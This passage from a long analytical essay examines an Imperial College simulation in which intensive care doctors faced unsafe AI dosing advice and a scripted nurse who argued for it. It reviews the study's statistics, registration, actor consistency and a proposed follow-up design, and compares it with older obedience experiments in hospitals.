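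The 36 doctors who kept their decision include the estimated seven who had accepted a dangerous dose and went on accepting it, so holding firm did not always protect the patient. On these figures, the number of doctors who would have let the dose through rose from seven of the 38 before the challenge to nine after it. A hospital that read only that 95% of the doctors kept their decision could easily miss that almost a quarter of the challenged trials ended with the dangerous dose going ahead.

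### How the account changed between versions

The researchers published the results several times, and some of the differences between versions affect how strong the evidence for a finding is. When escalations count as catches, the p-value for the rise from 83% to 92% is 0.027 in the 2023 preprint but 0.0823 in the 2025 paper. Only the preprint's value is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

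The second number is about three times the first. Festor and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests because running more tests makes a striking result more likely by chance. They also say that all their tests were two-sided, so they checked for a difference in either direction. But on the reconstructed counts, a two-sided test of 62 against 70 gives 0.055 before any correction. The preprint's 0.027 matches a one-sided test, which checks only one direction and gives half the two-sided value. Multiplying the two-sided value by three would give about 0.16.

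The comparison didn't need a statistical test, because the 70 decisions to stop or escalate include the 62 decisions to stop, and adding escalations can only raise the total. The test also assumes two separate groups, so its p-value isn't useful here. Statistics on these 38 doctors cannot show whether a senior doctor would have blocked the eight doses they escalated, which is the question that matters.

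The other two published tests on requests for help show the same pattern but remain significant after correction. Multiplying the two-sided p-values by three gives about 0.03 for the rise from 40% to 57% after unsafe advice, and about 0.01 for the difference between unsafe and safe advice.

The nurse's challenge became a primary objective only in the 2025 paper. A copy of the trial's registration published by Syfrah (2022) lists one primary outcome, the AI's influence on intensive care doctors, and four secondary ones: the participants' characteristics, their trust in AI, their confidence and their time spent looking at explanations. It lists neither the stopping decision nor the nurse's effect as an outcome. The team submitted the registration on 4 August 2022, 13 days after the first doctor took part.

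Registering outcomes in advance stops researchers from choosing the best-looking result after they have seen the data. This hardly matters for the stopping decision, because the difference between safe and unsafe advice is so large. It matters more for the challenge, because nobody had publicly specified whether the rate should cover all 38 doctors or only those who had rejected the dose, and the choice moves the result from 5% to about 6.5%. A figure as modest as 5% gives little reason to suspect that the researchers picked the more dramatic option, but the result is best treated as exploratory.

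Imperial College London also planned, in its registry entry, to compare doctors with positive and negative attitudes to AI, but the 2025 paper reports no such comparison. It would have been especially relevant to the challenge, because a doctor who already believes AI will benefit patients might find the nurse's case for new technology easier to accept.

The 5% in the 2025 abstract refers to answers about stopping the AI, not to changed doses. The 2023 workshop abstract, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, concludes that "the clinical team" would stop most unsafe advice, but the doctors made every decision by themselves, and in most challenged trials the only other member of the team urged them to let the dose through.

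That abstract also presents the unsafe doses as a stand-in for hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make with full confidence. The doses resemble hallucinations in how they were presented, since the simulated AI gave them without warning and as confidently as safe ones. But the researchers deliberately chose extreme doses, while a language model's mistake might be much closer to what a doctor would have prescribed anyway, and therefore harder to catch.

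### What a miss rate of 8% would mean for patients

The number of patients at risk also depends on how often an AI system gives dangerous advice. The experiment could not measure that, because the researchers set the share themselves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working system made an unsafe recommendation for 2% of patients, and that doctors neither stopped nor escalated 8% of those, as in the simulation. The share of patients who would receive an unsafe dose is then:

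0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016

This is 16 patients in 10,000, which leaves about 99.8% safe.

Most of the reassurance comes from the assumed 2%, because 98% of patients would still avoid an unsafe dose even if no doctor checked anything. The experiment is relevant only to the 8%, and the table shows the effect of changing the assumptions behind that figure.

| Assumption | Unsafe recommendations that get through | Patients affected per 10,000 | Patients safe |
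|---|---|---|---|
| Every request for help prevents harm | 8% | 16 | 99.84% |
| Every request for help prevents harm, but a colleague wins over 5% of the doctors who would have caught the error | 12.6% | 25 | 99.75% |
| Requests for help prevent nothing | 18.4% | 37 | 99.63% |
| No doctor checks the advice | 100% | 200 | 98.00% |

A switching rate of 5% raises the number of patients affected by more than half, but this large change in risk is hard to see in the share who are safe, which stays close to 100%. The calculation probably overstates the effect of colleagues, because it assumes somebody argues for the AI every time it is wrong, and a doctor who gives way might still call a senior.

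Sampling error alone has a similar effect. The 8% comes from six of 76 decisions, and its Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 16%, which corresponds to between 7 and 32 patients in 10,000. This interval doesn't account for each doctor having made two of the decisions.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that doctors are as good at catching the AI's errors in the patients where it tends to make them as they are in patients generally. This may not hold, because an unusual combination of illnesses may make errors more likely from both the AI and the doctor. Suppose doctors miss 2% of dangerous doses in straightforward patients and 14% in difficult ones, which averages 8% if the two groups are equally common. If nine in ten of the AI's errors concern difficult patients, doctors will miss 12.8% of those errors, and about 26 patients in 10,000 will be affected instead of 16.

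The extreme doses bias the estimate in the same direction. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe advice may lead them to overestimate how often doctors would stop it. If doctors failed to stop three in ten less obvious errors, the number affected would be 60 in 10,000.

Finally, a patient with septic shock needs many treatment decisions. If the 0.16% risk applied separately to each hourly recommendation, a patient who received 24 of them in a day would have about a 3.8% chance of at least one unsafe dose getting through. This calculation leaves out the bedside nurse, who might correct the dose in time.

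## How scripts, cases and actors are validated

The Imperial results are evidence about deference only if the unsafe doses really were unsafe, the nurse was played much the same way for every doctor, and the doctors who changed their answers did so because of the AI. The researchers mainly checked the doses. They report much less about the nurse's performance, and they had no comparison group to show why doctors changed their answers.

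### Whether the advice is really wrong

Three doctors on the research team designed the six cases around common causes of sepsis that a British intensive care doctor would know well. They then tested the cases on other doctors from Imperial's critical care research group. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that these doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Festor and colleagues also mention validation by an "independent panel of intensivists", which appears to be the same group. The pilot doctors did not take part in the experiment, but they worked at the same college as the case writers and may have shared their prescribing habits.

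With only two labels, some agreement will happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If safe and unsafe versions were equally common in the pilot, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86, which is still high. But overall agreement can be high even if most doctors reject one label. If the pilot doctors judged both versions of all six cases, there were 12 labels, and the 7% overall disagreement could mean that 84% of the doctors rejected one label and everyone accepted the other 11.

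The 38 doctors in the experiment matched the labels less often. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and let through 71% of the safe ones. Overall, they matched about 171 of 228 labels, or 75%, with a kappa of about 0.49. Most of the mismatches were safe doses that doctors blocked. These doctors were answering a different question from the pilot doctors, since they could block a reasonable dose because they preferred their own. For the man with pneumonia, the safe advice is plenty of fluid and no noradrenaline, but Festor and colleagues write in their notes on the case that starting both would also be reasonable. A doctor who wanted both could stop the safe advice without disagreeing with the researchers.

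Festor and colleagues justify the extreme doses on the grounds that it is hard to establish what a particular dose does to a particular patient and hard to recruit many doctors. In a small study, researchers learn more from doses that nearly everyone recognises as errors than from borderline doses that split opinion.

Ordinary disagreement between doctors helps show how extreme the unsafe doses were. Before seeing any advice, the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data chose doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.04 micrograms of noradrenaline and 217 millilitres of fluid. For the three women, the unsafe noradrenaline dose is between 0.45 and 0.66 micrograms higher than the safe one, which is 11 to 17 times the usual difference. Two of the men's cases are less clear-cut, with gaps only about four times the usual difference. Under the unsafe advice, the man with pneumonia would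 get 860 millilitres an hour less fluid than the safe rate, and the man with the infection under his skin would get 0.17 micrograms less noradrenaline than the safe dose. Doctors probably disagree most about fluid when a patient needs a lot of it, so the pneumonia case may be closer to a real difference of opinion than it looks in the table of doses.

Sepsis has no agreed best dose, so the label "unsafe" could be challenged as the researchers' opinion. Festor and colleagues accept that there is no ground truth and that an unusually high or low dose might suit some patients. They say they designed the unsafe advice so that most clinicians would find it inappropriate, and that other specialists confirmed this. They recommend that future researchers define safety using a panel of experts, legal documents that show which decisions could make a doctor liable, or both.

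I find no fault with that reply for gross errors.

A panel's vote works less well as a standard when an AI has found a better treatment than doctors now use, because the panel would probably reject that treatment too. A legal standard has the same weakness, since a doctor's liability usually depends on what other doctors would have done.

The label matters less for the nurse's challenge than for the finding that doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, because the challenge tests whether a doctor keeps to her own judgement, regardless of whether a panel would share it. The researchers need the label only if they also claim that giving way would harm the patient.

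Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that any line between safe and unsafe doses is arbitrary, because doses are continuous. They chose extreme doses to obtain a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The two changed answers are probably also a lower bound, since a nurse should find it easier to defend a dose that is slightly too high than one that is ten times too high.

The errors also need to resemble those of real systems. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that a simulated AI should communicate, respond, express uncertainty and fail as clinical systems do, and at the same response speed. The Imperial team took its definition of unsafe doses from its own earlier safety study of the AI Clinician, so the errors have some connection with a real system. But the team doesn't report how closely the invented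 doses resemble a working system's mistakes.

### Whether every doctor meets the same nurse

One member of the research team played the nurse in all 38 sessions and gave only standard answers to questions. Using one actor rules out differences between actors, but that person's delivery could still change over time, or they could press a trainee harder than a consultant. Both doctors who gave way were juniors, so even a slight difference in manner could matter. Using one actor also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the script from the effect of that person's voice and bearing.

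The actor playing the nurse wasn't blind to the purpose of the scene either. The nurse challenged doctors only after unsafe advice, so the actor knew the dose they were arguing for was dangerous and may have sounded half-hearted. According to Festor and colleagues' paper, Festor, Nagendran and Komorowski recruited the doctors and ran the experiments. They advertised in the local hospital trust, so some participants may have known them. If one of the three played the nurse, a doctor who recognised him would have heard a researcher trying out an argument, which is easier to dismiss than a nurse's worry.

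The fixed wording is also a problem because a doctor could easily conclude from it that the nurse is working through a list. All six of the nurse's main lines begin with "But", as a reply would, yet they stay the same whatever the doctor has just said. For example, if a doctor explains that 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline could cut off the blood supply to the 84-year-old woman's fingers, the nurse may answer that there is no point in having new technology if the staff don't make the most of it.

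*Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring* (Abshire, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial, run with the Johns Hopkins Simulation Center in Baltimore, that took far more care with its actors. The trial did not involve AI. It tested whether intensive care doctors who first wrote down a patient's prognosis would be more likely to offer comfort care when they met the family. An actor played the daughter of an 81-year-old man who was likely to die. Unlike the Imperial nurse, she had to be passive and never challenge the doctor. If the doctor told her that her father might die, she was to show surprise and emotion and ask a single question about what was most likely to happen.

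The team listed 20 questions and statements that doctors were likely to use, and wrote a response to each. They drew on published research and their own clinical experience, and included quotations from transcripts of real family meetings in intensive care. The actors then edited the lines to sound like people from Baltimore. Festor and colleagues don't say where the nurse's arguments came from. They describe piloting the patients and the AI's recommendations, but not the script.

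Candidates for the daughter's part auditioned twice, partly so the team could see whether they acted on criticism. The three chosen read through the script with the researchers, then rehearsed on video with doctors who weren't eligible for the trial. The team reviewed the recordings with the actors and repeated the rehearsal and review three times.

During the trial, two clinical fellows independently checked the video and transcript of every simulation. They counted departures from the script as errors, and called an error major if it could have affected one of the trial's main outcomes. It was a minor error when an actor said "I guess I'm the decision-maker", but a major one when an actor said she didn't know what something meant, because the doctor might respond by explaining the prognosis more clearly, which was what the researchers were measuring. An equivalent major error for the Imperial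 nurse would be adding that the dose did look rather high.

The three actors received comments straight after each performance, a written report later, and group sessions after 9, 32 and 77 simulations. They performed 44, 47 and 25 simulations, and their error rates differed significantly. The rate of major errors was 75% lower after the first group session (95% confidence interval 58% to 86%). Some of that fall probably came from practice, since errors also declined with each performance and the team analysed practice and feedback separately. Whether practice or feedback caused the fall, three rounds of rehearsal had not fully prepared the actors.

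Errors fell fastest over each actor's first 12 simulations. If the Imperial nurse improved at a similar pace, the first 12 of the 38 challenges, almost a third, would be the least consistent. The nurse had less to get wrong, though, because the role had only a few lines, while the actor playing the daughter had to sustain a whole conversation.

Few research teams have the resources for two reviewers. Abshire and colleagues suggest a minimum of one group feedback session after most actors have done at least ten simulations, plus individual feedback on a random 10% of performances. In the Imperial experiment, 10% would have been about four challenged trials.

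Other researchers have standardised actors with simpler rules or used hospital staff as actors. In *Exploratory study*, which compared a symptom checker with emergency doctors, the simulated patients had fixed answers and said "I don't know" to anything else. That is plausible for a patient, but a bedside nurse who kept saying it would seem incompetent. The confederates in *Is it valid to assess an individual's performance in team training simulation*, a randomised trial, were seven nurses and six medical support workers from an emergency department, who averaged 19 years of work experience. They had taken a five-day course in medical education and three days of training in simulation and the confederate's role. A real nurse could answer a clinical objection convincingly, but improvised replies are harder to standardise, and 13 people will vary more than one.

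Reporting guidelines give limited help. CONSORT and STROBE, the standard checklists for reporting trials and observational studies, both have extensions for simulation research. According to *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, researchers who follow them should say whether they are studying simulation or using it to study something else, and discuss whether the results would carry over to patients. But *A scoping review of simulation-based dental education* found that none of its six studies met the simulation-specific requirements. Abshire and colleagues report that the most recent guidelines they consulted for simulation-based education had no recommendations on training actors or assessing their performance.

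A more specific checklist covers studies with simulated patients, who are actors posing as patients or customers. Authors should report the number of actors, their relevant characteristics and training, how the study limited variation between actors, and, if they assessed it, how closely the performances followed the plan. *Using the Simulated Patient Method to Evaluate the Community Pharmacy Management* applied this checklist to eight studies. Five clearly described the training, but none clearly explained how it had limited variation between actors.

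By the same checklist, Festor and colleagues do well on variation, because they used one actor throughout. But they report no measure of how closely the nurse kept to the script, and no check on whether the doctors thought the nurse's objection was sincere. The doctors knew they were in a simulation, and one who suspected that the objection was a test might have held firm to pass it, or given way because the experimenters seemed to want that. The Johns Hopkins team collected doctors' views on realism and discussed them with the actors. At Imperial, the doctors already rated the AI's explanations after the experiment, so adding a question about the nurse would have taken very little work.

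### Why a doctor might change her answer

A doctor who changes her answer, even after a flawless performance of the script, may be inconsistent rather than deferential to the AI. If each doctor had a 3% chance of changing her answer when asked the same question again, two or more out of 38 would do so in nearly a third of experiments, without any persuasion. Repeating a question can also hint that the first answer was wrong, and the nurse ends the first argument by asking whether the doctor is really sure.

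Doctors may also agree with the nurse out of politeness. The machine that would deliver the dose is hypothetical, so agreeing carries no risk and ends an awkward conversation. A doctor who agrees during the test might still turn the pump down on a real ward.

Fear of legal blame is harder to classify, because a doctor who changes her decision for this reason has changed her view of the risk to herself, not of the AI's competence. If the legal argument always comes last, she could also be responding to being pressed a third time. Researchers would need to vary the order of the arguments and record which one came just before the doctor changed her decision.

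Another feature of the experiment makes doctors less likely to change their decisions. By the time the nurse objects, the doctor has already committed to a decision several times in front of the researchers. Most people like to appear consistent and may defend a decision they have stated publicly even after they start to doubt it. On a ward, a nurse might object before the doctor had committed to a decision.

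The briefing probably also made the doctors less likely to defer, because it gave them a good reason to reject advice from a tool not yet tested on new patients. A hospital that had bought such a tool would be more likely to introduce it as tested and approved. The observed 5% may therefore be too low as an estimate of how often doctors would give way on a ward. It may also be too high as an estimate of deference to AI, because some of it could be inconsistency or politeness.

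Doctors may also defer to wrong advice whether it comes from an AI or a person. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which doctors received chest X-rays with right or wrong advice and were told that it came from either an AI or a radiologist. They were susceptible to wrong advice whichever source they were told it came from. Perhaps two doctors would also have given way if the Imperial nurse had defended a dangerous dose recommended by a consultant.

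### A design that separates the explanations

The following proposed design and its calculations are original. The design combines safe or unsafe advice with a nurse who argues for the advice, argues against it, or neutrally asks the question again.

| Advice | Nurse argues for it | Nurse argues against it | Nurse only asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Can a colleague talk doctors into a dangerous dose? | Can a colleague rescue doctors who missed the danger? | How often do answers change without any argument? |
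| Safe | Can a colleague win doctors over to good advice? | Can a colleague talk doctors out of good advice? | How often do answers change without any argument? |

The neutral nurse might say, "Can I just check, would you stop this or let it run?" She would ask three times, in slightly different words, so that the doctor faces as many interruptions as in the other groups but hears no reasons.

The doctor would give her first answer. A computer would then randomly assign the nurse's part, separately for doctors who had blocked the advice and doctors who had allowed it. Unlike at Imperial, the doctor's decision would not determine which arguments she heard. Conversations in which the nurse argues for the doctor's decision are a useful check, because hardly any doctors should change their answer after a colleague agrees with them.

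Among doctors who first block an unsafe dose, the effect of the arguments is:

share who change when the nurse argues for the dose − share who change when she only asks again

If 15% of doctors facing an unsafe dose change their decision after the nurse's arguments and 5% do so after the neutral question, the arguments account for 10 percentage points. The researchers would then make the same calculation for doctors who had blocked a safe dose. If the arguments accounted for 30 percentage points in that group, doctors would be listening to the nurse but still using their judgement about the patient. Equal effects would be more worrying, because the danger of the dose would have made no difference.

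Challenging safe advice as well means that an actor without clinical training would not need to know which doses were dangerous, and so could not reveal them by tone of voice.

The six groups leave some questions open. The researchers could detect politeness by asking for a final prescription on a tablet after the nurse has left. They could separate deference to the machine from deference to people by labelling the same dose as a consultant's suggestion for half the doctors. They could also test the effect of commitment by letting some doctors hear the nurse before giving any answer, and the effect of the briefing by telling some that the tool had passed a trial on new patients. Each addition divides the doctors into smaller groups, so it makes sense to start with one or two.

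Researchers would also need to record the doctors' reasons. A doctor who keeps to her decision because the patient's lungs are filling with fluid has done better than one who keeps to it because she dislikes computers. There is no established way to score this difference. Shaikh and Eppich note that the usual tools for rating teamwork in simulations were designed for interactions between people and do not measure the quality of a decision to override an AI.

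### How many doctors it would take

The most important comparison is between the nurse who argues for an unsafe dose and the nurse who only asks again. Suppose the true rates of switching are 15% and 5%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of doctors in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

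A slightly different version of the formula, which pools the two rates to calculate the margin of error, gives 141. About 140 per group is a reasonable target. With 38 per group, the study would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

The requirement depends heavily on how persuasive the nurse is:

| Switching after neutral question | Switching after arguments | Doctors needed per group |
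|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 50 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,060 |

These numbers include only doctors who first block the unsafe dose. At Imperial, doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so a study would have to recruit about 169 doctors to get 140 in each group, or 338 for both groups. Abshire and colleagues report 116 simulations over roughly a year, and at that pace the comparison would take about three years. The same comparison for safe advice would need about 480 recruits per group, because doctors blocked only 29% of safe doses.

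Challenging each doctor more than once would reduce the number. Decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so three challenges provide less information than three doctors would. If the correlation between one doctor's decisions is 0.3, the number needed in each group is:

140 × [1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3] / 3 ≈ 75

But a doctor who has already met an argumentative nurse may expect the next challenge. The researchers would need new arguments for each case, and should check whether doctors become harder to persuade as the session goes on.

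A realistic first trial would use only two of the six groups, both with unsafe advice, and compare the nurse who argues for the dose with the nurse who asks again. The trial would probably have to recruit at several hospitals, which means using several actors, so it would also need the kind of monitoring the Johns Hopkins team used.

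## Experiments with scripted colleagues and no AI

Researchers had used scripted colleagues in hospitals for more than fifty years before the Imperial experiment. An actor, sometimes speaking only by telephone, gives a wrong order, makes a dangerous mistake or reports false information, and the researchers record whether staff go along with it. Because no machine gives advice, these experiments show what pressure from other people can do by itself. In most of them the scripted colleague outranks the participant, but in the Imperial experiment the scripted colleague was a nurse arguing with a doctor.

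### Telephoned overdoses

In the best-known of these experiments, from 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested nurses who did not know they were in a study. Simply Psychology's review, *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and asked each one to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. He then told the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams, saying that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills contained no drug, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient could take one.

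Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the overdose. Hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on a telephoned order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. None of them had ever met Dr Smith, and only one asked who he was.

The researchers interviewed the nurses soon afterwards. About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who missed the overdose, but not those who had read the label and trusted the doctor more.

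The nurses also said that doctors often ordered drugs by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused, so an order that broke the rules was not unusual for them. Hofling's team put every nurse in the same situation, so the result can't separate the effect of the doctor's authority from that of habit, hurry or having no one to ask.

In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with another overdose order. This time the caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, a common sedative, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give it. Both samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for the share of nurses who obeyed is 78% to 99% in Hofling's experiment and 3% to 33% in Rank and Jacobson's.

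JoVE's *Obedience*, a teaching text, attributes the drop to the chance to discuss the decision with others. The experiment can't support such a specific claim, because Rank and Jacobson changed three conditions at once, and the two experiments cover only two of the eight possible combinations. Nurses may also have become more willing to refuse in the eleven years between the experiments.

Judging by the 1966 interviews, the doctor's name is the least likely explanation. Hardly any of Hofling's nurses had doubted the unfamiliar caller, and a familiar name should make an order more credible, although nurses may also find it easier to argue with a doctor they know. The familiar drug is a more likely explanation. A nurse who gives Valium regularly knows the normal dose, so she is less likely to miss an overdose or to assume the doctor has a special reason for it. Colleagues could have had a similar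 effect, since any of them might notice what the nurse on the telephone had missed. Researchers would have to vary the drug and the colleagues separately to choose between these two explanations.

### What nurses said they would do

Hofling and colleagues also described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 of them said they would refuse the order. By contrast, 21 of the 22 nurses who received the actual call obeyed. The comparison is imperfect because the 33 came from a different hospital, most were students, and nobody was on the line telling them to hurry.

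Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study with similar findings. Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults online to predict the outcome of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which 65% of participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The adults expected much less obedience than this, and less from themselves than from other people. Telling half of them the real figure made no significant difference to their predictions about themselves.

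The Imperial doctors were more involved than someone filling in a questionnaire, but they too only said what they would do. People seem to overestimate how firmly they would resist, so the doctors' answers may overstate how often they would step in.

### Seniors who make mistakes in simulation

According to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would not accept Hofling's deception without strict conditions. Later researchers have turned to simulation, where participants at least know they are being watched. Anaesthesia suits these experiments because trainees work beside their supervisors and a mistake can kill a patient within minutes.

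Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, had a supervisor order anaesthesia trainees to transfuse blood into a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances, for religious reasons. Most trainees complied. Most still did not question the order when the team had no hierarchy. Trainees have usually spent years working under senior doctors, and one simulation with a flatter team may be too short to change their habits.

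Some of the trainees who gave the blood may have followed their own judgement, believing that saving the patient's life came first or doubting that the refusal was legally binding.

Reasons like these apply less to a wrong drug order. In 2020, according to Simply Psychology, Delaloye and colleagues had an actor playing a senior doctor give 48 teams an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug during a simulated children's resuscitation. Half the teams followed it (Wilson interval 36% to 64%). Those teams tended to have members who challenged poorly and an actor who behaved more hierarchically.

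The actor's behaviour could have influenced the team's, or the other way round, since an actor may become more domineering when a team is meek. Either way, the portrayal of the senior doctor varied even though the role and scenario were the same.

### How researchers score a challenge

Few trainees say nothing when a senior makes a mistake, so researchers have to decide which remarks count as a challenge. Several of the anaesthesia studies use the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Score. Advocacy means stating one's view of the problem, and inquiry means asking for the other person's reasons. A trainee might say, "I'm worried that her oxygen is falling. What will we do if this tube doesn't go in?" The lower levels cover questions and suggestions, and the top two cover direct challenges.

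The choice of cut-off can completely change a study's result. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) tested 59 students in Canada. Forty were training as respiratory therapists, who help to manage patients' breathing, and 19 as paramedics. The researchers told them the study was about personality and learning. Each student came in to help a senior anaesthetist, played by an actor, who was failing to put a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The actor brushed off questions and offers of help and kept trying, whatever the student did. An instructor told him through an earpiece when to say, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here."

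Violato and colleagues counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor to stop or saying that he was harming the patient. By this measure, 38 of the 59 students (64%) challenged him. The researchers also report that every student realised the patient was in danger, and that almost all of them read the oxygen level and heart rate aloud. If reading these aloud counted as speaking up, nearly every student did so.

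Some of the remarks were very indirect. When the oxygen saturation had fallen to a dangerous 74%, one student said, "I think that's a little low." In some of the first sessions, the actors were unsure of the procedure and plainly did it wrong. One student asked about the instrument that opens the way for the tube, "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?", but did not tell the doctor to stop.

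Students who never made a direct challenge spoke up about as often as those who did, between four and five times a minute. Those who never challenged averaged four questions or suggestions and five readings of the oxygen level, in scenes that lasted about 123 seconds. Those who did challenge averaged three of each in 77 seconds.

Reading out the figures leaves the senior to draw the conclusion. Obstetric trainees used the same tactic, called "messaging", in *Facing hierarchy*, a study of eight residents whose supervisor made a dangerous decision in a simulation. It lets the trainee avoid an argument and works if the senior is listening, but the Canadian actor had been told not to listen. A real anaesthetist might have stopped on hearing "74" and then "70", so the 21 students who made no direct challenge might still have protected a real patient.

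Scoring takes judgement even with a strict definition. Two people scored the videos independently, agreed on 51 of the 59 students (a kappa of 0.67), and settled the rest by discussion. The Imperial researchers avoided this problem by asking the doctor a yes-or-no question, but her answer does not show how strongly she held her view.

### A relative in the room

Half of the Canadian students also had to deal with the patient's distressed sister, played by another actor. Challenges were more common in this group, although the researchers had added the sister to overload the students' attention and expected the reverse.

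| | Respiratory therapy students who challenged | Paramedic students who challenged | All who challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister present | 17 of 20 | 8 of 9 | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Sister absent | 6 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |

The difference is large and clear for the respiratory therapy students. There were too few paramedics to show one.

The sister was probably an ally and a reminder of what was at stake as well as a distraction, because the actor playing her was told to question both the doctor and the student and to show concern for the patient. Violato and colleagues noticed that her distress sometimes prompted students to act. The experiment is therefore a poor test of mental overload, though it is interesting as a test of how another person's presence affects students.

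In contrast, cancer staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* said that the presence of patients, relatives and co-workers made it exceptionally hard to decide whether to speak up, partly because they feared damaging the patient's relationship with the colleague at fault. The two findings could both hold if the effect depends on what the relative is doing. Staff have a reason to keep quiet in front of a relative who suspects nothing, but that reason no longer applies if the relative is already protesting.

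The effect of the actor's line about responsibility is harder to assess. Of the 49 students who heard it, 28 (57%) went on to challenge the doctor directly and 21 did not. The other ten all challenged him, either before he could use the line or by talking over him. This difference does not show that the line silenced people, because the boldest students had already spoken. Testing its effect would have required choosing at random which students heard it.

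The anaesthetist offers to take the blame, which makes it easier for the student to do nothing. The Imperial nurse's legal argument, by contrast, is that the family may blame the staff, which could make the doctor reluctant to be the only one disagreeing with the AI.

### Whether training raises the scores

A well-known remedy is the two-challenge rule, under which staff raise a concern again if the first response doesn't settle it, and take further action if the second doesn't either. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to trainee anaesthetists, using simulated cases that gave them reasons to object to other professionals. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that the trainees then challenged other doctors more often and more effectively.

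*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* discusses this result alongside a similar workshop by Raemer and colleagues, which produced no statistically significant change. Pian-Smith and colleagues had told their trainees to expect opportunities to speak up, and were surprised that the scores were not much higher. People who hold back when they know the exercise is about speaking up will probably hold back more on an ordinary shift.

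The type of training may matter. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) found that anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor performed better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received only general teamwork training.

Violato and colleagues tried a much lighter intervention, a writing exercise a week before the simulation. Half of their students wrote about how obedience can lead to medical errors and what they would do to prevent one, while the others wrote about a holiday, a place to study or a pastime. Writing about obedience had no detectable effect, but with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large improvement, for example from 50% to 82%. All the students had practised speaking up in class about three weeks before the simulation, and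 more than a third still made no direct challenge.

Practising the actual words looks more promising than reflecting on the dangers of obedience. Raemer's result calls for some caution, though, because that workshop also taught tools for speaking up.

A nurse trained to persist will be more effective when she is mistaken as well as when she has spotted a real danger. The inquiry half of the technique offers some protection, because a doctor who has to explain her reasoning can correct the nurse.

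### False readings from colleagues

People also follow colleagues who have no authority over them and make no request. Kaba, Beran and White studied medical and nursing students who took a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, in a simulation. Members of the research team reported false values. According to the summary in *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education*, most students in each group then reported the same false values.

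The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Beran's team that used no scripted colleagues. Medical students on clinical placement had to draw fluid from a model of a knee that already had needle holes in the wrong place. Most of them put the needle in the same wrong place, although nobody had told them to and no senior doctor was waiting for an answer. The holes were enough to influence them because they suggested what other people had done.

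These students may have gone along out of real doubt rather than timidity. A beginner whose reading differs from everyone else's has good reason to suspect her own technique, and a student who sees a cluster of holes may reasonably infer that they mark the right spot. The researchers could have separated real doubt from politeness by asking students to write down their readings in private, since a student who still wrote the false value would probably have believed it.

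The Imperial script used general arguments about AI, so it did not test this kind of influence. A doctor can dismiss a general argument and keep her own view of the patient, but she relies on colleagues' readings to form that view, so she can't dismiss them as easily. Although doctors at Imperial rarely switched, they might still have a strong tendency to accept false information from the same nurse.

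### Pressure up and down the hierarchy

Hofling's nurses, Sydor's trainees and the Canadian students all faced somebody senior, whereas the Imperial doctors faced a nurse, and only 5% of them gave way. From the older experiments, we would expect few doctors to give way to a nurse, even if they are fairly deferential to people senior to them. The result is evidence about doctors under fairly mild social pressure, but it is little evidence about nurses or trainees under pressure from a doctor.

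The rates also aren't directly comparable, because the two studies treated inaction differently. A Canadian student who did nothing counted as having failed to challenge, whereas an Imperial doctor who did nothing counted as having held firm, because she had already rejected the dose. Doing nothing therefore raised the apparent rate of deference in Canada and lowered it at Imperial. Some of the gap between 36% and 5% would probably remain even if the two groups were equally deferential.

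The older experiments also study the person who objects, while the person who hears the objection follows a script. The Canadian anaesthetist would have kept failing however well a student argued. These results can't show how a doctor responds to a nurse's objection, which the Imperial experiment was designed to measure.

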